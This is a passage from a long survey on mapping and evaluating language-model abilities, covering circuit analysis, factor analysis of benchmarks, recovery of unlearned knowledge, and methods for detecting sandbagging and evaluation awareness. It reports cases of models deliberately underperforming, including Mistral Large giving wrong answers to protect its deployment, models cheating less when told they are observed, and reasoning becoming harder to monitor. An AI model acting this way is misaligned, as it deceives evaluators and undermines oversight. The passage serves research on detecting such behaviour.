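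Some evidence also points to a common core. Twenty circuits from repeated searches shared just 11 connections, but those 11 alone gave the right answer over 90% of the time. Removing any one of the three most important connections from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so all three would have looked irrelevant if tested one at a time. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. However, Chen and colleagues found good circuits without these three connections when they treated the task's two word orders separately.

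Yavuz found a milder version of the same problem in three small models. The models usually answered a two-step riddle, such as one about *The Lion King*, differently after 12 neurons' values were copied from a simpler question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the answer changed, either of two non-overlapping sets of neurons could change it.

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for prediction or control without being unique. Uniqueness matters more when researchers compare models. If two searches of one model can return very different circuits, a difference between the maps of two models may come from the search rather than from the models. Researchers would need to show that maps of different models differ more than repeated maps of the same model.

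### Which checks rule out which errors

A matched control of random neurons rules out general damage, but it didn't reveal Yavuz's steady signal, because random neurons don't supply that signal either. Swapping in values from other questions of the same kind revealed it.

A double dissociation rules out the explanation that one task is just easier to disrupt than the other, but it doesn't show that the parts are specific to the two tasks. Jonas and Kording's map of the chip marks each single-game transistor with its game, so disabling some probably stopped only Donkey Kong, and disabling others only Space Invaders. That would be a double dissociation in a chip with no modules for either game.

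Testing the located parts on new datasets helps with this problem by ruling out parts that matter only because of a peculiarity of the original test, as the game transistors probably did. Han and colleagues' neurons for formal reasoning pass such a test, because neurons located with one task also matter for others in the same domain. But a part used in every task would pass too, so researchers should also check that the part stops mattering for tasks it shouldn't affect. The neurons for Yavuz's riddles had similar effects on reworded versions of the same riddle and much weaker effects on other riddles.

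The best protection against a wrong label is agreement with a mechanism that other researchers have worked out independently. The two main "mathematics" heads that Bair and colleagues located match such a mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues had already found that these heads copy numbers, which also corrects the label. Similarly, an engineer who knows that a transistor belongs to an adder won't mistake it for part of Donkey Kong. Nobody has yet worked out a mechanism in comparable detail for writing programs or exploits, so this check isn't available for the abilities where a wrong label would matter most.

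## What benchmark scores alone reveal about the structure of abilities

Researchers can study how abilities are organised without looking inside any model, by comparing many models' scores on the same tests. Scores on tests that depend on the same ability should rise and fall together. This evidence is easy to gather because public leaderboards already contain most of the scores. To add to it, an internal map has to predict something that these patterns don't.

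### Factors in a table of scores

The usual method is factor analysis, which psychologists have used for about a century to study human intelligence. It looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations between many tests. Here are invented scores for four models.

| Model | Arithmetic | Algebra | Reading | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 64 | 64 | 52 |
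| B | 64 | 52 | 88 | 64 |
| C | 56 | 48 | 32 | 36 |
| D | 32 | 36 | 56 | 48 |

Arithmetic and algebra have a correlation of 1, and so do reading and summaries. Between a mathematics test and a language test, the correlation is only 0.28. Two factors are enough to reproduce all sixteen scores. The first, g, is 1 for models A and B and −1 for C and D. The second, s, is 1 for A and C and −1 for B and D. Then:

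arithmetic = 60 + 16g + 12s

reading = 60 + 16g − 12s

For model A, this gives 88 in arithmetic and 64 in reading, as in the table. The multipliers, called loadings, show how strongly each test depends on each factor. Here g looks like general ability and explains 64% of the variation in standardised scores. The other 36% comes from s, which measures whether a model is better at mathematics than at language.

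But a description with no general factor fits equally well. It has a mathematics factor and a language factor, with a correlation of 0.28 between them. The scores can't show which description is right, so "one general ability" and "several related abilities" may be two ways to summarise the same data. Real scores also contain noise, and researchers have to decide how many factors to keep.

### Three factors, or one

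*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to apply this method to language models. It used the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variation, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next token of ordinary text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on language modelling.

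With so few models, the results are fragile. The three factors fitted the data rather poorly, although a second method that copes better with small samples found much the same ones. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two closely related OpenAI models, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while the next best model scored 1.04. Those two models account for about 78% of the variation in reasoning scores, so any test on which they did especially well would load on this factor. That may be why the tests that load most heavily on it are one of common misconceptions and one of social bias, with mathematics only third.

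Later analyses have mostly found one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. But it also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between the programming test HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, though few models had scores on both.

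*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed individual questions from six benchmarks and settled on three factors. One came mainly from two common-sense benchmarks and another mainly from TruthfulQA, the test of misconceptions. Factors like these might reflect separate abilities, but they might also reflect the format or style of particular tests.

### Predicting one ability from others

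A few factors can still be useful for prediction, whatever they represent. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. This method is closely related to factor analysis and finds the weighted combinations of tests on which models differ most. The first component, roughly an average of all eight tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

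They then used a model's three component scores, S₁ to S₃, to predict its accuracy on a different task:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α))

The β values show how much each component matters for the task, and α reflects how easy the task is. Suppose only the first component matters, with β₁ = 2 and α = −3. Models that score 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 on it should then reach accuracies of 12%, 50% and 88%. The ability improves smoothly across these models, but an evaluator who saw only the weakest and strongest might think it had appeared suddenly.

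Ruan and colleagues tested this on tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because performance seemed to jump at a certain scale. For unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with relatively little compute and used it to predict the results of 30 models trained with more. These predictions were much more accurate than those based on training compute alone. The formulas they published in May 2024 also gave accurate predictions for models released later, including Llama-3.1-405B.

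The same approach, applied to the scores of weaker models, predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, which has to act over many steps. HumanEval had a large weight in the prediction, which suggests that programming ability matters for agents. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

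These results show that eight ordinary scores can already predict a lot about how a model will do on a ninth test, so internal maps have a high standard to meet.

### Rating the questions

Factor scores are relative to the models in the sample, so adding a new generation of models can change the old models' scores and the factors themselves. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by rating the questions.

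GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Most of the scales describe an ability or a field of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or natural science. A rating of 0 means the question doesn't require the ability, and 5 means it requires a very high level of it. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers use only questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand on that scale. They plot the model's success rate against the demand level and fit a curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, a figure that doesn't depend on how other models did.

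A profile of abilities can explain individual failures. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, it will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the demand on the second scale is twice the model's ability. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026, Nature version) gives a real case. A distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both test mathematical reasoning. Its abilities on the three most relevant scales were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands no more than level 2 on any of these scales, whereas OlymMATH Hard questions often demand level 4 or 5.

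For each of 15 models, the researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right. The average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Predicting from a model's average score would give an AUROC of 0.5, because every question would get the same chance of success. A LLaMA model trained to predict success from the text of the question did about as well as the classifiers on familiar tasks, but reached only 0.79 on unfamiliar ones and fell much further on new benchmarks. So the ratings seem to describe something that carries over to new kinds of question.

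Some of this success probably comes from recognising questions that are hard for every model. That helps someone decide whether to trust an answer, but it is less informative about how one model differs from another. The scales are also categories the researchers chose, and GPT-4o's ratings on some of them were highly correlated. A profile with 18 numbers therefore doesn't show that a model has 18 separate abilities.

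### Rising together and sharing parts

Factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, so even a perfect one wouldn't show which abilities share parts of a model. A map such as the one by Han and colleagues describes which neurons different tasks share within a single model.

A model trained for longer on more text usually gets better at both arithmetic and French, so scores on the two will correlate across models even if the abilities have no neurons in common. Abilities that share neurons can also have uncorrelated scores, just as people with neat handwriting aren't necessarily good at throwing, even though both skills use the same hand. And if every model closed brackets equally well using the same small group of neurons, factor analysis would miss that group because the scores wouldn't vary.

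Some abilities in language models may improve together even though they use different parts of the model. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length were better both at logic and mathematics and at working out what other people think. In Han and colleagues' map, formal and social reasoning use mostly different neurons. Both findings could be right if the training improved two separate sets of neurons. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, and the evidence for a social module is weak.

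Factor analysis also assumes that a test depends on the same factors, to the same degree, in every model. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) questions this assumption, since the same question may measure different things in different models. It suggests statistical methods for finding groups of models with different factor structures. These methods need only test scores, but they could miss groups that solve a problem differently but get similar scores.

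An ablation study can produce something like factor loadings for a single model. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) located the weights that matter most for each of ten abilities in Llama-3.1-8B, set them to zero, and tested the model on ten benchmarks. They divided each drop in score by the intact model's margin over guessing. If a model scores 80% on a test where guessing gives 25%, and the ablation lowers this to 58%, the result is 22/55 = 0.4.

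Most benchmarks depended on several abilities. GSM8K depended most on the weights for recalling knowledge and understanding relationships, and only moderately on those for quantitative reasoning, perhaps because its problems require more reading than arithmetic. But the researchers didn't exclude weights that matter for text in general, so the "knowledge" weights may do something much broader than recall facts.

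### Comparing the two structures

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) compares what benchmarks share inside a model with how their scores correlate across models. For each of eight benchmarks, it recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the end of at least one question. It measured the overlap between two benchmarks as the number of shared features divided by the number in the smaller set. Across all 28 pairs of benchmarks, the correlation between feature overlap and score correlation was 0.68.

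General ability complicates this comparison, because models that have trained for longer tend to do better on everything. The researchers therefore calculated how strongly two benchmarks correlate once their correlations with MMLU are taken into account:

adjusted r₁₂ = (r₁₂ − r₁ₘ r₂ₘ) / √((1 − r₁ₘ²)(1 − r₂ₘ²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two benchmarks, and r₁ₘ and r₂ₘ are their correlations with MMLU. If r₁₂ is 0.80 and the other two are both 0.90, the adjusted value is (0.80 − 0.81)/0.19 = −0.05, so general ability explains the whole relationship. If r₁₂ is 0.95 instead, the adjusted value is 0.74. With this adjustment, the match between feature overlap and score correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.76.

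So feature overlap and score correlations can give quite similar structures, at least for these benchmarks. If feature overlap only reproduces the score correlations, it adds no information for someone who already has the scores, but it requires running one model instead of many.

Eight benchmarks is also a very small sample, and the 28 pairs aren't independent, because each benchmark appears in seven of them. Some of the overlap may reflect how much material a benchmark contains. MATH covers 63% of GSM8K's features, while GSM8K covers only 10% of MATH's, so MATH activates about six times as many. A benchmark that activates so many features will tend to include many of those activated by a smaller one, whatever abilities the two require. The researchers also measured only which features were active, without ablating any.

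Similar wording might also explain the result, since code benchmarks look alike and activate similar features. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, because similarity of meaning was almost unrelated to score correlation (0.01) across 8,099 pairs of benchmarks after adjusting for general ability. Measuring text similarity for the eight benchmarks in *Qwen-Scope* would be a more direct check.

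Neuron or component overlap is also hard to measure consistently. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), one circuit-finding method gave overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between tasks in Gemma-2 models, including identical circuits for Boolean logic and the Mary and John task. With another method, typical overlap fell from about 0.38 to nearly zero as one selection threshold rose. Low overlap also does not prove that two tasks use unrelated computations. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) studied tasks about repeating sequences, such as months, weekdays and musical notes. Their circuits shared few neurons (a median overlap of 0.12), yet activity from one task could partly repair damage to another.

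### A test of what the map adds

Han and colleagues' 46 tasks would be a good basis for a stronger comparison. Six models are too few for reliable score correlations, but researchers could run the same tasks on a hundred open models of varying ability. For each of the 1,035 pairs of tasks, they could then measure the neuron overlap within models, the score correlation across models and the similarity of the questions.

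Researchers could also compare factors. Burnell and colleagues suggested testing ablated versions of models to get more data for factor analysis. If all the versions came from one model, they would differ only in which parts had been disabled, so the factors would describe the structure within that model. Han and colleagues' ablations already provide most of the data for this.

Finding that the two structures differ wouldn't show the map is useful, since one of them could be noisier. Researchers would also need to predict some further behaviour, such as how training a model on one task affects its performance on another. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) examined this for 24 pairs of tasks. Training on one task usually made the model worse at the other, and the harm tended to be greater when the two tasks shared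 more components. Freezing the shared components during training prevented some of the harm, which suggests they were partly responsible.

However, score correlations and question similarity might predict the same harm. Researchers could test whether neuron overlap adds information by fitting one predictor on those two measures and another on all three, then comparing the predictors on tasks and models not used for fitting.

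## Abilities that a model has but does not show in tests

Comparing models by their test scores works only if the scores reflect what the models can do. A main reason to look inside models is the hope of finding abilities that the tests missed.

An ability can stay hidden because of weak elicitation, such as poor prompts, too few tokens or no tools. It can also be hidden by sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance caused by either the developer or the model itself. A third cause is failed "unlearning", where a developer trains a model further to make it forget something but only stops it from using the knowledge. A low score looks the same in all three cases. A better prompt often fixes weak elicitation but may have no effect in the other two cases.

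### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well unlearning works. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget biology with dangerous uses, and saved eight versions of the model for each method. Adding one public model brought the total to 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five tests that search for an effective prompt and six that modify the model by disturbing its activations, pruning its weights or briefly fine-tuning it.

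The table gives scores in per cent on the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing gives 25%. It covers four of the eight methods.

| Unlearning method | No attempt at recovery | Best prompt | Best modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Random misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 |
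| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

With representation rerouting, the best prompt recovered 2 of the 44 lost points and the best modification recovered 40. Only tamper attack resistance held up well against fine-tuning, but it also left the model barely able to write fluently.

Most of the biology knowledge must still have been in the weights before fine-tuning. For six of the eight methods, a single update on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points, and one update can't teach a model much biology. Fine-tuning could have taught some of the biology again, since some of the training text came from biology papers, but it used at most 16 updates and 128 examples. If an ability includes whatever a model can do after brief training, these models never lost their ability in biology.

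The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt in 64 of the 65 models. It did so in 60 of them when the prompts came from a method that UK AISI had kept from most of the researchers. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what a clever user might extract with prompts. It is also a realistic test for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them.

Che and colleagues also tried to predict how much the most effective prompt would recover from each model. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.77 when they used four prompt test results as predictors. It rose to 0.83 when the four could include results from modified models, which raises the share of variation explained from 59% to 69%. This increase measures the added information, but it is shaky because all the models came from the same original, and versions saved during one training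 run resemble each other. Four tests can also be chosen in 5 ways from the five prompt tests, but in 330 ways from all eleven tests. If the researchers reported the best set of four each time, the larger pool had far more chances to fit well by luck.

### Adding noise to the weights

Random damage to a network should make it worse. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that it might make a sandbagging model *better*, if the damage disrupts whatever holds the ability back before it ruins the ability itself. They added a random number to each weight and retested the model, at 100 noise levels and with five sets of random numbers. They then calculated

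improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

For models that had not been prompted or trained to underperform, the average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14, depending on the model and benchmark. It was slightly above 1 partly because the best of 500 noisy scores will usually beat a single score by luck. For models that had been made to underperform, the average ratio ranged from 1.18 to 10.3. A very high ratio can come from a low starting score rather than an enormous hidden ability, since a rise from 8% to 80% gives a ratio of 10 and a rise from 40% to 80% gives only 2. A simple classifier that used only the ratio detected sandbagging with 96.2% accuracy in models that were not in its training data.

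Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, gave wrong answers on a mathematics test without being told to do badly. While looking through some files, it had found a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It then solved 20 of 30 word problems, and in some of its written reasoning it wrote that it was giving a wrong answer to protect its deployment. Two versions with noise added to their weights solved all 30 and did not mention the note.

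Tice and colleagues had only this one case of sandbagging without instructions or special training. They also expect the method to work less well on harder tasks such as software engineering, because noise may break a fragile ability as easily as it breaks the sandbagging.

### An audit with concealed abilities

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a much harder test at AISI with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models and concealed abilities in two of them, using a method that let it confirm the abilities were still there. One of the two, Cedar, underperformed on many tests, and the other, Oak, only on a set of hacking challenges. The remaining three models were benign, though two had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

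The second team spent 160 person-hours without permission to train the models and judged one of the five models correctly. It was over 90% confident that each benign model was sandbagging, and it named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train, it judged two correctly, which is no better than chance. The table compares the main methods, including two that the researchers tried only after they knew the answers.

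| Method | What it judges | Where an ability was concealed | Where nothing was concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading answers and varying prompts | Outputs | Missed Cedar, flagged Oak | Flagged all three benign models |
| Deception probes | Activations | High scores for Cedar, nothing usable for Oak | Double negatives set the probes off |
| Training on one demonstration | Outputs of the trained model | Restored the full ability in both | Some gains of about 10 points |
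| Noise (tried afterwards) | Outputs of the altered model | Average ratio of 1.09 | Average ratio of 1.04 |
| Autoencoder features (tried afterwards) | Activations | Some suspicious features | A suspicious feature in an unaltered model too |

Output tests were misleading for Cedar, whose wrong answers looked like those of a weaker model. Prompts raised Cedar's scores less than those of some benign models, and even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised the benign models' scores. Yew, one of the benign models, was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with added layers that do nothing, but the team had expected a more capable model and was 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging.

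The researchers had trained the probes to tell a model's activations on honest statements from those on dishonest ones. Cedar's scores were clearly higher than normal across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. Later analysis confirmed that the scores were higher when Cedar was underperforming than when the researchers unlocked its full ability. Here the activations contained evidence that the outputs lacked. But the team had seen false alarms and couldn't tell what the probes were detecting, so it largely ignored the probes.

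For the training test, the team took one correct answer from a stronger model and trained each suspect on it repeatedly. This always raised Cedar's performance above the full level it had been concealing. In later tests, it also raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points. The team had run out of time to try this on Oak during the game. It had trained Oak only on other tasks, and it withdrew its correct suspicion when Oak's hacking did not improve.

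Benign models improved too, so the method is a poor detector of sandbagging. One gained 10 points on hard science questions, and another, which everyone knew was benign, gained 10 on reasoning tasks. Under the rules, a concealed gap of 10 points counted as sandbagging, so no threshold could catch every real case without also flagging some benign models. Oak gained 35 points, although only 13 points of ability had been missing. The demonstration must also have improved its performance in other ways, perhaps by showing it how to use the tools. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the best score, which would tend to inflate every gain.

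Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using such training to remove underperformance, without first determining whether it was deliberate. They note that earlier work, including Hofstätter and colleagues' *The Elicitation Game* (2025), had also restored concealed abilities with a few examples. Training a model not to refuse requests, a milder treatment that had worked in some of those studies, restored no abilities in the audit. The successful method also needs correct answers to train on, which may not exist for tasks such as open-ended research. A model that underperformed for its own reasons might also resist training better than models that people had made to underperform.

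### Access without a map

Fine-tuning and adding noise both require access to the weights, but the testers don't need to know what any part of the model does. They change the network and then run an ordinary benchmark, so the new scores belong with B, not M, in the formula for added information. Che and colleagues' improvement from 0.77 to 0.83 is evidence for letting evaluators modify a model, but not for functional maps.

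Probes and autoencoder features use internal evidence. The probes in the audit detected something like dishonesty, which could give an evaluator a reason to look harder but didn't indicate what Cedar could do. The autoencoder features were harder to interpret. A feature described as acknowledging possible errors was more active in Cedar during tests than in ordinary conversation, but its strength was only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging. In the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging, the most active feature during tests concerned refusing unethical requests, though the model hadn't refused any. Taylor and colleagues suggest that disabling such features and seeing how the score changes would give stronger evidence, but they didn't do this.

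None of these studies found a hidden ability by recognising its module. To do that, researchers would have to map the ability in a model that shows it, find the same parts in a model suspected of having it, and show that those parts still work even though the model scores low on tests.

Detecting a hidden ability would be difficult with maps like Han and colleagues', which need correct answers that a model hiding the ability rarely gives. Evaluators would need to map an earlier version or a closely related model that performs normally. Kum and colleagues' results give some hope that such a map would transfer, since a map of one model's coding weights could still be used to disable coding in compressed and retrained copies. However, finding the mapped parts intact might be weak evidence of a hidden ability if those parts serve several abilities. For example, a model that writes ordinary programs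 well would have working coding weights whether or not it could also write exploits.

Che and colleagues have released 64 of their models, which would suit a first attempt. Researchers could map the biology knowledge in the original Llama model, measure how well the parts they locate still work in each unlearned copy, and check whether this helps predict how much of the knowledge fine-tuning restores, beyond what the prompt tests already predict. They would probably have to map neurons or weights, because the five attention heads that Bair and colleagues located for the same questions hardly mattered in a similar model.

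### Models that suspect a test

Hidden abilities matter more if models can tell when someone is testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure doesn't measure how often the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on that possibility.

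Written reasoning may also reveal less as models improve, as Lindsey warned. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Mistral Large revealed what it was doing by writing down why it was answering wrongly, but a model that can do this much unwritten reasoning might not need to write down its reasons.

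Anthropic also looks for awareness of testing in a model's activations. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, internal readings linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a choice it made. The figure for the earlier Opus 5 was 32%. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

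Evidence on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models handled warnings and obstacles during long tasks. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large one. Correct and false descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

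A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) fits this pattern. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating. Adding one line to tell the model that the environment measured agents' behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The line reveals the purpose of the test as well as its existence, so it may work for the reason Hsu and Arnesen found. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

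These experiments measure how models choose to behave, and an ability test might be different. To sandbag, a model would need to recognise the test, have a reason to do badly and be able to do badly on purpose. There is good evidence that recent models often consider whether they are being tested. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report from December 2025, states that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but that AISI had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. Mistral Large underperformed without being instructed to, but only after researchers had given it a reason. The AISI report is now a year old. Developers take sandbagging seriously enough to check for it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, includes a section on deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological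 and nuclear risks.

### What outside evaluators can inspect

A developer can run any of these tests on its own models, but outside evaluators often can't. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators usually get "black-box" access. They can query a model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, but can't see its activations or change its weights. In the sandbagging audit, a team that relied mainly on outputs missed Cedar and suspected every benign model.

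Testers also have little time. AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 160 person-hours in the audit were at least a full working week for a team of three or four that had already developed most of its methods.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. The lowest is black-box access with minimal information about the model. The middle level adds a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities, and the highest lets evaluators read activations and gradients and fine-tune the model. They think all three can count as appropriate under the code, with the lowest suited to minor updates. On that reading, a company could sometimes comply without letting anyone outside the company train the model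 on even one demonstration.

Companies have reason to be cautious, because deeper access could expose trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. But evaluators don't need a copy of the weights to run most of these tests. A company could let them submit training examples through a controlled interface and report the model's scores after training. The noise test requires even less access, since evaluators never have to see the weights that the noise changes. To draw a functional map, though, they would need activations and gradients for thousands of inputs, or at least permission to disable chosen components and retest the model many times.

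Evaluators also need to see more than the final version of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only that version, shortly before release. It argues for evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees. It mainly concerns harm during development, but access to earlier versions would also help with hidden abilities. If an earlier version could do something that the final one apparently can't, evaluators would know which ability to look for and could map it in the earlier version.

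## Whether internal measurements predict behaviour better than outputs do

A map adds information only if it predicts behaviour better than the model's outputs already do. Few of the researchers who drew maps tested this, but three other groups have compared predictions based on a model's internals with predictions made without them. Researchers at Stanford and Harvard found that using the internals gave better predictions on simple, well-understood tasks, while researchers working with Anthropic found no advantage on real conversations.

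### Checking a price check

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether an item's price lies in a given range, for example whether $7 is between $5 and $10. The model was right 96% of the time, but this fell to 91% when the prices were in another currency and to 80% when the question contained typos. The researchers wanted to predict which answers to the altered questions would be wrong.

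They started from a mechanism that earlier researchers had worked out. The model checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and it says "yes" if both checks pass. To find where the model stores the results of these checks, Huang and colleagues took pairs of familiar questions that it answers correctly. They copied part of the residual stream from one question into the other, and searched for the directions in which this changes the answer as the mechanism predicts:

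new activation = (original activation outside those directions) + (copied activation inside them)

Suppose the activations are (1, 5, 2) on one question and (−1, 3, 7) on another, and the check uses only the first number. Copying that number from the second set of activations into the first gives (−1, 5, 2), which changes the result of the check and nothing else. In the real model, the result of the lower check was in layers 8 to 10, and the result of the upper check was in layers 11 and 12.

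The prediction method, counterfactual simulation, uses these locations. Say the model answers "yes" when asked whether £6 is between £4 and £9. If it used its normal mechanism, both checks must have passed. To test the lower check, the researchers take a familiar question that the model got right, such as whether $3 is between $5 and $10. Here the price fails the lower check and passes the upper one, so the model says "no". They then copy in the result of the lower check from the £6 question. If that result really represents a pass, the model should now say that $3 *is* between $5 and $10. They repeat this with many familiar questions, test the upper check in the same way, and calculate

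score = copies that gave the expected answer / all copies

A low score suggests that the model reached its answer to the £6 question in some unusual way, so the answer is more likely to be wrong. The researchers don't need to know the right answer to the altered question or have examples of wrong answers to train on. A "no" is harder to interpret, because either check could have failed and the model seems to skip the upper check when the lower one fails.

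### Familiar and altered questions

In four other tasks, Huang and colleagues had the model complete the sentences about Mary and John, name the country that a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and follow an instruction to pretend it knew nothing about Harry Potter. The mechanisms for the last three are less complete. For MMLU, the researchers used only a mechanism for selecting a lettered option, which doesn't explain how the model does law or algebra.

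The researchers compared their method with the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to the tokens in its answer. They also trained an ordinary probe to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the prompt. Half the answers in each test were wrong, and they scored each method by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5.

The paper describes methods based on known mechanisms as comparable to confidence scores, or slightly better, on familiar questions. That is true for MMLU, where the best confidence score reached 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785, and for Mary and John (0.935 and 0.999, in the same order). The gap was larger for prices (0.804 and 0.907) and Harry Potter (0.682 and 0.919). But the ordinary probe came close to counterfactual simulation, averaging 0.88 over the five tasks against 0.90.

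The researchers then altered the questions in two ways per task, which lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten cases, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Here are seven of the ten cases, with the highest-scoring version of the confidence score for each.

| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
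|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Mary and John, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Countries, prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Countries, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

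The probe's results show that access to activations isn't enough to predict errors reliably. When the researchers reworded the Mary and John task, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. Many places in the network held information that predicted errors on familiar questions, but few still predicted errors on altered ones, and those few were mostly places the model used to produce its answer.

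Another experiment with countries shows how confidence can fail as a predictor. The prompt began with two solved examples about cities in the same country. When that country was Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation did about equally well (0.933 and 0.932). When it was Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and confidence scored only 0.739, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.931. Perhaps the examples led the model to answer "Suriname" confidently for cities in other countries.

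Counterfactual simulation beats the confidence score clearly enough to be good evidence that it uses information the score doesn't contain. A more direct test would combine the two and measure the improvement over confidence alone. Counterfactual simulation also needs many extra runs of the model for each question. With the same computation, an evaluator could have asked each question several times in different words and checked whether the answers agreed. Huang and colleagues didn't include that comparison, so their result doesn't show that internal measurements beat the best behavioural method that uses the same amount of computation.

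A part that strongly affects the answer is not always useful for prediction. Some activations in earlier layers had large effects when the researchers swapped them, but they predicted errors on altered questions poorly. The researchers suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not it answers correctly. An ablation map would show the same parts as important, so importance alone is a poor guide to which parts an evaluator should monitor.

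### Predicting which rule a model learned

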